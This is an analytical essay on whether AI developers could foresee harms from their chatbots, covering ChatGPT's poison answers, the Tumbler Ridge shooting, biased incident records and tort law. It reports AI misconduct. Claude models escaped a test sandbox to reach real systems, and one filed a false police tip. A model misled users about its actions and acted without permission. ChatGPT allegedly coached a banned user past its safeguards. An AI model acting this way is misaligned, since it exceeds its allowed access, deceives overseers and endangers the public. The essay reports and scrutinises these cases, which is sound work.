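If 500 people had each sent ten such questions over a year, they would have sent about one in 180 million of ChatGPT's prompts, far too few to be likely to turn up in random testing or in the conversations OpenAI replayed. But since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, OpenAI had been hiring scientists to ask such questions deliberately, and they had found that ChatGPT sometimes broke its own rules in longer conversations.

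OpenAI told the Journal that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that could hurt people, and evaluates every model before release. It said it could "identify and disrupt" attempts to obtain dangerous biological information, and that it notifies the authorities when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The suspensions support OpenAI's claim that it can identify such attempts. A suspension prevents further questions, but the user keeps any instructions ChatGPT has already given.

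In the autumn of 2025, according to the Journal, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating, although employees were still finding troubling answers after the model's release. A company may rate a model cautiously before launch and then learn that it gives novices less help than feared, so the change isn't necessarily suspicious. But the timing is concerning, because a lower rating can also mean that the rules require fewer safeguards. Outsiders would need to see the test results behind the decision to judge it.

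Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would get in the way of health researchers. The concern is valid, since a doctor treating a poisoned patient may ask about the same substance as a poisoner. OpenAI has since created a programme that gives approved researchers and organisations access with fewer automatic restrictions, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. This weakens the case for giving everyone else detailed answers, though it won't help a student or a doctor who hasn't applied.

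OpenAI had therefore foreseen the danger. It had named the danger in public, assessed the model for it and detected people who tried to exploit it. Critics object that it released the model with safeguards that still let some of these answers through, and did not disclose what it then found. Users put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok. People familiar with those conversations could not tell whether the users wanted weapons or were only testing the chatbots' limits.

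### How much a chatbot adds to a library

Dangerous answers matter less if anyone could have found the same information elsewhere. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers have similarly argued that other alarming transcripts do not "meaningfully increase" what an untrained person can do, and that many of the tests used older models.

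Some scientists agree that knowledge isn't the main obstacle. Making a viable virus takes equipment, specialised skills and repeated laboratory practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who used to work in a Defense Department laboratory, compared viruses to complex machines, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

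Ynet also describes a study, however, in which ChatGPT did better than most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory procedures. Unlike a book, a chatbot may be able to explain why a reader's experiment went wrong. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from AI, told the Journal that chatbots could already help a lone attacker who had studied some biology at university to plan a small attack. He thought a well-funded terrorist group might use one in place of years of specialised training.

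The two sides are partly talking about different weapons. The practical obstacles Palacios describes are greatest for a virus that could cause a pandemic. They are much smaller for some poisons, which most of the ChatGPT users asked about, although a poisoner would usually kill far fewer people. A fair test of the added danger would compare people who have a chatbot with people of similar training who have only books and a search engine. Expert reviewers can confirm that an answer is accurate, but this alone doesn't show the user needed a chatbot to get it.

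### Claude's false tip to the police

Developers also have to monitor what their models do on their own, when no user means harm. In July 2026, during Anthropic's own testing or internal use, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The website had marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

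A similar delay had already come to light. In April 2026, Claude models being tested for hacking ability began to reach real computer systems over the internet, although they were supposed to stay inside a closed simulation. Nobody noticed for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own.

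Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day of that review and stopped all its hacking tests. The tests had run without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally applies to released models. The evidence had been in the company's own files, and the long delay was mostly because nobody had looked. Anthropic went on to scan 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, so the volume of records did not prevent a search once the company decided to do one.

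These were internal tests, so they can't show how quickly Anthropic notices misuse by customers. But they come with dates for both the event and its discovery, which readers need to judge a company's claim that it caught something quickly. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code campaign doesn't include both dates.

### Why the public record is misleading

The harmful uses that make the news aren't a fair sample of all cases, a problem statisticians call a selection effect. If a developer's staff find a fault in March and fix it before a release in April, there is usually nothing to report, but if they miss it and a journalist finds it in May, it becomes a story. Someone who counted news stories might therefore overestimate how often outsiders find harmful uses first.

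The distortion can be very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's products have 100 serious faults. Staff find 90 before release, fix them and publicise five. Outsiders find eight of the remaining ten and publicise them all. Outsiders therefore found 62% of the 13 publicised faults, but only 8% of the 98 faults that anyone found.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers find misuse before outsiders do. Occasionally a problem found before release becomes public. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Developers may more often fix such faults and launch the model,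 and few outsiders would then hear of them.

Confidentiality agreements hide other cases. In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from April of that year. Relman could not name the chatbot because of an agreement with its maker, according to Método Viral. The company added some safeguards, which he considered inadequate. Testing found the problem before release, but the public can't check whether the company solved it.

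Counting news stories also fails to distinguish who found a problem from who made it public. OpenAI had found the conversations in which ChatGPT gave answers about poisons, and had suspended the accounts, long before the Journal broke the story. The Journal learned about them partly from employees, but a count of news stories would credit journalists with the discovery.

Developers' own publications have the opposite bias, because each company chooses which of its finds to announce. In February 2026 OpenAI publicised a case in which ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). That August it announced that it had banned accounts spreading pro-Russian propaganda, according to Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia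 ChatGPT accounts* (2026). Both announcements showed OpenAI's safeguards working against foreign actors. OpenAI made no comparable announcement about the people who had asked ChatGPT for poisons and received instructions.

Anthropic's report on the Claude Code campaign was less flattering, since its product had helped hackers break into real organisations. The report still partly served the company's interests, because Anthropic used the case to argue that defenders need models like Claude and could present itself as having caught a foreign state. Threat reports are valuable evidence that monitoring finds misuse, and they have become more extensive. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and hacking groups, links 37 numbered threat groups to Anthropic's report of September 2026. But readers cannot tell from such reports how much misuse a company missed, or how much it found and did not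 disclose.

A legal duty to report would make the record depend less on what companies choose to announce. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Congressional leaders would hear of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The public would get a fairer count only if the government published the reports.

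## The Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia. Staff reviewed her conversations about gun violence, considered telling the police, and banned the account instead. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

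OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm. It had been looking for users who might be planning violence, and it found the shooter's account eight months before the attack. People now dispute how dangerous the shooter looked in June 2025 and whom the company should have told.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

The Wall Street Journal revealed the earlier flag ten days after the shooting. Its anonymous sources said Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company to contact the police, according to Hindustan Times' *Canada summons OpenAI executives on Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's ChatGPT use*.

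OpenAI confirmed the outline of these events in a letter of 26 February from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

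O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it did not detect her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

### The dispute over who decided

Seven victims and their families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Their lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, also represents Adam Raine's family. One complaint, on behalf of 12-year-old survivor Maya Gebala, alleges that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders refused, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

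On 2 September, 30 people who had been at the school, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed similar suits. They also alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, had overruled the safety team. They blamed Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, or someone under him, and said that Altman approved the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in their choices.

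| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| How serious did the account look in June 2025? | Staff found no credible and imminent planning | The safety team found a credible threat to real people |
| Who decided against a report? | Lehane took no part; the investigators and lawyers report to Kwon | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| How did she return? | She got past a system meant to catch banned users | OpenAI's own help page explained how to register again |

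The evidence that some staff wanted to call the police is fairly strong, because the Journal's sources said so before anyone had sued and OpenAI admits that it considered a referral. The evidence against Lehane is much weaker. The plaintiffs make their claim about him "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove, and he is not a defendant. Who made the decision matters a good deal for the lawsuits but less for what the company could have foreseen, because on either account its staff had seen the danger and argued about it.

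The employees had that argument before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight influenced neither those who wanted to call the police nor those who disagreed. Outsiders don't know how often staff had urged reporting someone who then harmed no one.

### A threshold that depended on timing

OpenAI's rule at the time was to tell the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The attack came about eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly.

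In that case, the problem was the rule. Whether a threat is imminent is a poor test for planned attacks, which can take months to prepare, because an early warning is more useful than a late one. The test is sensible for emergency calls, when officers have to decide whether to break down a door that night.

OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. She wrote this 16 days after the shooting, when OpenAI could hardly have given any other answer. Her statement still amounts to an admission that a workable rule could have caught this case, since the new criteria require no information the reviewers lacked.

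O'Leary said OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests the work started before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by then, staff could have applied them to accounts the company had recently banned for violence, and might have reported Van Rootselaar in time. The letter does not mention any such review.

"I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account," Altman wrote in a letter dated 23 April. Gebala's mother, Cia Edmonds, replied that the apology "raises more questions than it answers", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*.

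### What the ban achieved

A ban doesn't stop a user who can easily open another account. The Gebala complaint cites an OpenAI help page that explained how people with deactivated accounts could register again "immediately" with another email address or a variation of the same one. OpenAI may have written the page for customers who had lost their accounts for harmless reasons. But it is easy to foresee that banned users will try to open new accounts, and the company had built a system to catch those who did.

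A ban without a report can also make a dangerous user harder to watch. She learns that somebody has noticed, and if she comes back under another address, the next reviewer lacks the history that made the first account alarming. OpenAI's lawyers say that the shooter's use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. All the messages from November onwards came after the ban.

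In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were some of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations. According to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that OpenAI closed her first account after she asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios at a real shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT allegedly gave her tactical advice and told her how to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not disclose its sources, and its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. If the report is accurate, though, the failure went beyond not calling the police, because the chatbot went on helping a person the company had already banned for violence.

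### How far false alarms excuse the decision

The usual defence of a high threshold for reporting users to the police is that a lower one would produce too many false alarms, a problem that also complicates the search for people trying to make weapons. Suppose that a chatbot has 900 million weekly users and that one in ten million of them, or 90 people, is planning an attack. A detector that catches 99% of the planners finds 89 of them. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else, it produces about 90,000 false alarms. If the company sent every flagged name to the police, officers would question about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker they found.

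This is a very good reason not to report automatic flags. It is a much weaker excuse for what OpenAI did in June 2025, because by then people had looked at the account. Suppose that human reviewers keep 90% of the real cases and dismiss 99% of the false alarms:

| Stage | Real attackers | False alarms | Share who are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 89 | 90,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After one human review | 80 | 900 | 1 in 12 |
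| After a second review that works as well | 72 | 9 | 8 in 9 |

All these numbers are invented, and the last row is too optimistic. The innocent users the first reviewer doesn't clear are the ones who look most dangerous, so a second reviewer will find them harder to dismiss. Review also misses 17 of the 89 real attackers in this example. But even one fairly good review raises the odds that a flagged user is a real attacker about eightyfold. If one report in 12 concerned somebody who was planning a mass shooting, most people would probably accept 11 unnecessary police visits.

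The most important figure is how many accounts reached the same stage of review as Van Rootselaar's. It was probably small, since a dozen employees can't debate thousands of cases. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing how many accounts its reviewers considered for referral in 2025 and how many they reported.

OpenAI's recent figures suggest that a looser referral rule need not overwhelm the police. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many referrals concerned planned violence or how many were false alarms.

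Developers report other crimes, such as child sexual abuse, far more often. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Deciding to report is easier in these cases because the law requires it and the images are often illegal in themselves, whereas a violent fantasy usually isn't.

Reviewers who have only a transcript will always find it hard to tell a fantasy from a plan. In this case the police had some of the missing context. They had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. A report from OpenAI would have let officers consider the conversations alongside that history. It might still have changed nothing, since they already knew the household.

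### The privacy case against wide reporting

OpenAI said after the shooting that it tries not to report too readily, because an unannounced police visit can distress young people and their families. This is a serious concern. Many people tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and some may stop if they think a dark remark could lead to a police visit. That could include people who want help with violent thoughts, who especially ought to keep talking to somebody.

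Michael Geist, a professor of internet law at the University of Ottawa, opposes a low legal threshold for reports to the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compares chatbots to email and says people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their messages and report them. He says OpenAI's process, from what he has heard of it, "sounds quite reasonable", and that "hindsight's hindsight". Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, warns that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what companies would send them under a duty to report. He also thinks that rules made in response to a horrific crime often fail to prevent the next one. Sharon Polsky, who heads the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies should have to work for the state.

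These objections are strong against a law that would make companies hand over every disturbing but legal conversation, but weaker against reporting the few accounts that trained reviewers consider a threat. The comparison with email is also weaker than it seems, because OpenAI already scans conversations for violence and has staff read the ones it flags. Van Rootselaar had therefore lost most of her privacy before anyone mentioned the police. The remaining harms to her from a report would have been the police visit itself and the risk that officers would mishandle it.

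Some responses are stronger than a ban but milder than a call to the police. Since July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for violence. Such a notice is less frightening than a police visit and reaches people who know the child. But OpenAI had not yet introduced parental controls in June 2025.

Geist proposes that companies be more open about the standards they use, and he would accept a law requiring this if they refuse. Openness would not reduce users' privacy, and people could use the standards to decide what to tell a chatbot. If the standards had been public earlier, outsiders could have criticised the imminence rule before the shooting.

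### The comparison with a therapist

American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence. Therapists are an exception because of a Californian case, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a Berkeley student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly held the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who recognises, or ought to recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A later California statute protects therapists from most claims that they failed to do so, unless the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

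Gebala's lawyers argue in the complaint that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed therapist, and that this created a special relationship with some users and gave OpenAI a duty to act on a credible, foreseeable threat. They quote Altman, who said on a podcast in July 2025 that young people especially use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

OpenAI rejected the comparison to a therapist in a filing of 18 November 2026 (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026). Its lawyers argue that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). They add that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

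ChatGPT's lack of a licence doesn't fully answer the argument, because the plaintiffs complain that it did a therapist's work without one. But OpenAI still has a good point, because a therapist sees a limited number of patients, knows them over months and is trained to judge whether they are dangerous. A duty on anyone who listens to a troubled person's confidences would also cover friends and bartenders.

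The plaintiffs' harder problem is the lack of a known target. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* knew whom his patient wanted to kill. OpenAI could not have warned the school, and could only have told the police that a user seemed dangerous. That difference may defeat a claim modelled closely on *Tarasoff*, but a call to the police might still have helped, because officers could have asked whether she had access to guns even without knowing where she might use them.

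The plaintiffs' best evidence, which doesn't depend on therapy, is that people OpenAI employed to spot threats allegedly spotted this one and recommended reporting it. The complaint also argues that the company knew of earlier attackers who had used ChatGPT, including the man who blew up the Cybertruck in Las Vegas and the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has acknowledged finding an account associated with the Florida gunman soon after that attack, about two months before it banned Van Rootselaar.

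### The courts and the Canadian response

British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The local school district has also sued, and by November there were 41 suits. The plaintiffs variously allege negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all the suits, arguing that it had no duty to call the police, that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's conversations, and that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. On 17 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear OpenAI's earlier request to have the cases moved to British Columbia.

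Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if the company did not change its approach quickly. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use. Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

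In late September British Columbia was still pressing Ottawa to change the law. Niki Sharma, then its attorney general, asked for Criminal Code amendments that would make it clearer how to hold companies and individuals accountable for what an AI system does. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that the offences could cover recklessness or wilful blindness. Such changes would let courts punish a company after an attack, whereas a reporting rule would set out how its reviewers should handle future accounts.

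British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its dealings with Van Rootselaar, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce the information in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

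On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. The company will publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The report will be most useful if it gives both the number of accounts that reviewers referred and the number they considered but did not refer.

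More evidence about June 2025 may come out sooner. OpenAI had asked Corley to keep the chat logs secret, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and a US law on stored communications. She refused on 3 December, noting that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy and that much of the material was already public, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about making explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs' largely unredacted complaints are due on the public record on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). If they quote the messages that OpenAI's reviewers read, outsiders will be able to judge for the first time how close the decision was.

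## What the law treats as foreseeable

The people suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting variously accuse it of negligence and of supplying a defective product. Many others who blame an AI developer for an injury make the same claims. American courts have long held makers of cars, drugs and machines liable on both grounds. Both claims depend partly on what the company could have foreseen, but neither requires it to have predicted the exact event.

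### Negligence

A person who sues a company for negligence in the United States has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a real injury. Foreseeability matters at each step, but courts don't always require the harm to have been foreseeable in the same amount of detail.

In 1992 the Supreme Court of Florida held that an electricity company owed a duty to Thomas McCain, whose mechanical trencher had struck an underground power cable, because its cables created a general, foreseeable danger to people who dig. The company did not have to predict that McCain would dig in that spot. To decide causation, a court asks whether the injury that actually happened was a foreseeable result of the company's carelessness, even if the exact sequence of events was a surprise. The law therefore requires more than the ability to name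 a broad category of risk, but it does not require a forecast of the particular failure.

To decide whether a company was careless, courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment also used this formula. In Hand's version, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss.

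Suppose a developer could pay specialists $200,000 to test its chatbot in long conversations with suicidal users. Without the tests, there is a 2% chance of a death that a court would value at $20 million, so the expected loss is $400,000. If the tests have a 60% chance of revealing the fault in time, they save $240,000 on average, which is more than they cost, and a developer that skips them is negligent. If the chance is only 40%, they save $160,000, and skipping them is reasonable.

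The Hand formula for negligence sets a demanding standard for large developers, because testing a chatbot costs about the same whether it has 10,000 users or 500 million, but the probability that somebody dies rises with the number of users. Jurors rarely have reliable figures, and hindsight bias can inflate their estimate of that probability. A developer also can't defend itself by saying that it never thought of the test.

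### What makes a design defective

Under strict product liability, an injured person can recover money from the maker of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. The rule is less strict than its name suggests when the alleged defect is in the design. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states consider instead, or in addition, whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

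Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases say that safer designs existed, such as firm refusals on self-harm or software that ends a conversation in a crisis. An article for defence lawyers on Mondaq, a legal news site, predicts that these claims will depend on evidence that such alternatives were feasible. Comparisons of rival products, such as the CCDH study of ten chatbots, can supply some of that evidence.

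Some developers may argue that the test doesn't suit language models. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that it is usually impossible to trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming. This makes it harder to explain why a chatbot failed, but a plaintiff can still propose a different filter or training method and test whether it would have helped.

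A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a risk it knew or could have known about. The plaintiff then has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is difficult if the user was already ignoring on-screen warnings.

These product rules apply only if the chatbot is legally a product. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service" in the coordinated California cases. A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would classify certain AI systems as products.

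### When someone else commits the crime

A shop that sells a kitchen knife to an ordinary customer is not usually liable if he stabs somebody. Lawyers call his decision to commit the crime a superseding cause, meaning that it relieves the shop of responsibility. But a company is still responsible if the risk of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was there to keep burglars out.

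A developer that adds safeguards against violent requests has foreseen that some users will want to commit violence, so arguing only that the user committed a crime would be a weak defence. The developer has a better argument if the chatbot's answers seemed harmless, since chatbots have many purposes and most people who ask about guns or crowds mean no harm.

Plaintiffs who accuse a company of aiding and abetting a crime must prove that it actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help, not just that it should have known. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim against Twitter over a terrorist attack, because the terrorists had used the network in the same way as everyone else.

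### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, applied several of these rules to a chatbot in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the app. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account of the facts is true and decides only whether it could support a legal claim.

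Garcia argued that the company had a special relationship with her son because it controlled an app aimed at minors. Conway found no authority for that, but she accepted the broader argument from the McCain case that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public, and that they were in a position to control that risk. Garcia had therefore alleged enough to establish a duty. Her complaint made many allegations that the defendants knew of the danger.

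Conway also distinguished the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and allowed Garcia to sue over features such as the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems and the characters' human mannerisms. National Law Review reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while the Mondaq article describes the question as still open. Conway did answer it, but only for design claims and only at that early stage.

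The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway said she was not prepared, at that point, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to George Mason University (2026). They agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

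The ruling has been influential for a decision that binds no other court. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that it would encourage more lawsuits. He thought plaintiffs might win early rulings but eventually lose, or the lawsuits might overwhelm the AI industry. A ruling that a case may continue is much easier to obtain than a verdict, and because this case settled, it never tested whether the claims could win one.

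### The Florida State University suits

The next important Florida case concerns a crime against strangers. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Police identified him as Phoenix Ikner, a ChatGPT user, who pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 the family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design created an "obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public" (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

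Elizabeth Mall, a bystander whom the gunman injured, sued in July. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified weapons from pictures Ikner had uploaded, explained how to operate them, and told him when the student union was busy. It also alleges that ChatGPT discussed how many victims would attract national attention and what would happen after a mass shooting at the university. Her lawyers accuse OpenAI of cutting back its safety testing to release models faster.

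OpenAI has answered with a series of requests to dismiss the suits:

- In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
- In October it argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", as Field (2026) summarised the filing.
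- In November it asked the court to dismiss amended versions of the suits, on the ground that established law does not recognise such claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

The argument that ChatGPT only provided facts is strong if the court looks at each answer separately. Students, parents and caterers have reason to ask when a student union is busy. Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions "not obviously asked with murderous intent". But Mall's lawyers describe one person who asked about school shootings, lethality, a particular gun and a specific crowded building. If he asked about all of these within a short time, the combination was far more alarming than any one question. The dates and order of the messages therefore matter a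 great deal.

Mall's lawyers also claim that the gunman would have been "unable" to carry out the attack without ChatGPT. That is hard to believe, because people committed such attacks long before chatbots existed. The lawyers may not need to prove this, since many courts ask only whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. But they will still have to show that the chatbot contributed something the gunman would not have gotten from a search engine or a walk across the campus.

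The Chabba family also sues for negligent entrustment, which usually applies to someone who gives a dangerous object to a person plainly unfit to have it, such as by lending a car to a drunk friend. The claim fits awkwardly here because OpenAI opens ChatGPT to almost everyone and would have to learn of the danger from users' conversations.

Conway's distinction between design and content may help the plaintiffs, who attack ChatGPT's memory, its tendency to agree with users and its system for passing dangerous conversations to human reviewers. A California judge relied on the same distinction on 9 June 2026, when she upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube over harm to a young user. An article on Mondaq (2026) reports that she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had hurt the plaintiff regardless of the content she saw. The distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot,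 because users experience most of its design through its words.

According to the same article, Section 230, the federal law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, will probably help AI developers less than it helps social networks. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI can't easily argue that they are someone else's.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

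In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting, and in June he sued the company. On 28 September he asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026).

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance (an unreasonable danger or interference that affects the community). According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states want changes to how ChatGPT works, financial penalties, and a ban on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI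 can ensure that the AI shares human values. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that "no system is perfect" and that the company had introduced protections for different ages, as quoted in Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

The deception claims, like those in the Virginia and Oregon suits over Grok, depend on what the company told the public, not on whether it could have predicted a particular death. Records of known weaknesses would be very useful to the states, even if no single weakness was certain enough to prove negligence.

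Officials have also made it harder for developers to claim they could not have foreseen harm. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers, citing at least six deaths and demanding more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The letter is good evidence that the companies had notice before any later harms, but weak evidence of what anyone should have known when Adam Raine died eight months earlier. National Law Review therefore goes too far in concluding that "We couldn't have known" is no longer a winnable argument.

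### Europe's rules on misuse and defective software

The European Union's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use of a system outside its intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Under this definition, OpenAI could not dismiss a use as unforeseeable just because its terms of service prohibited it.

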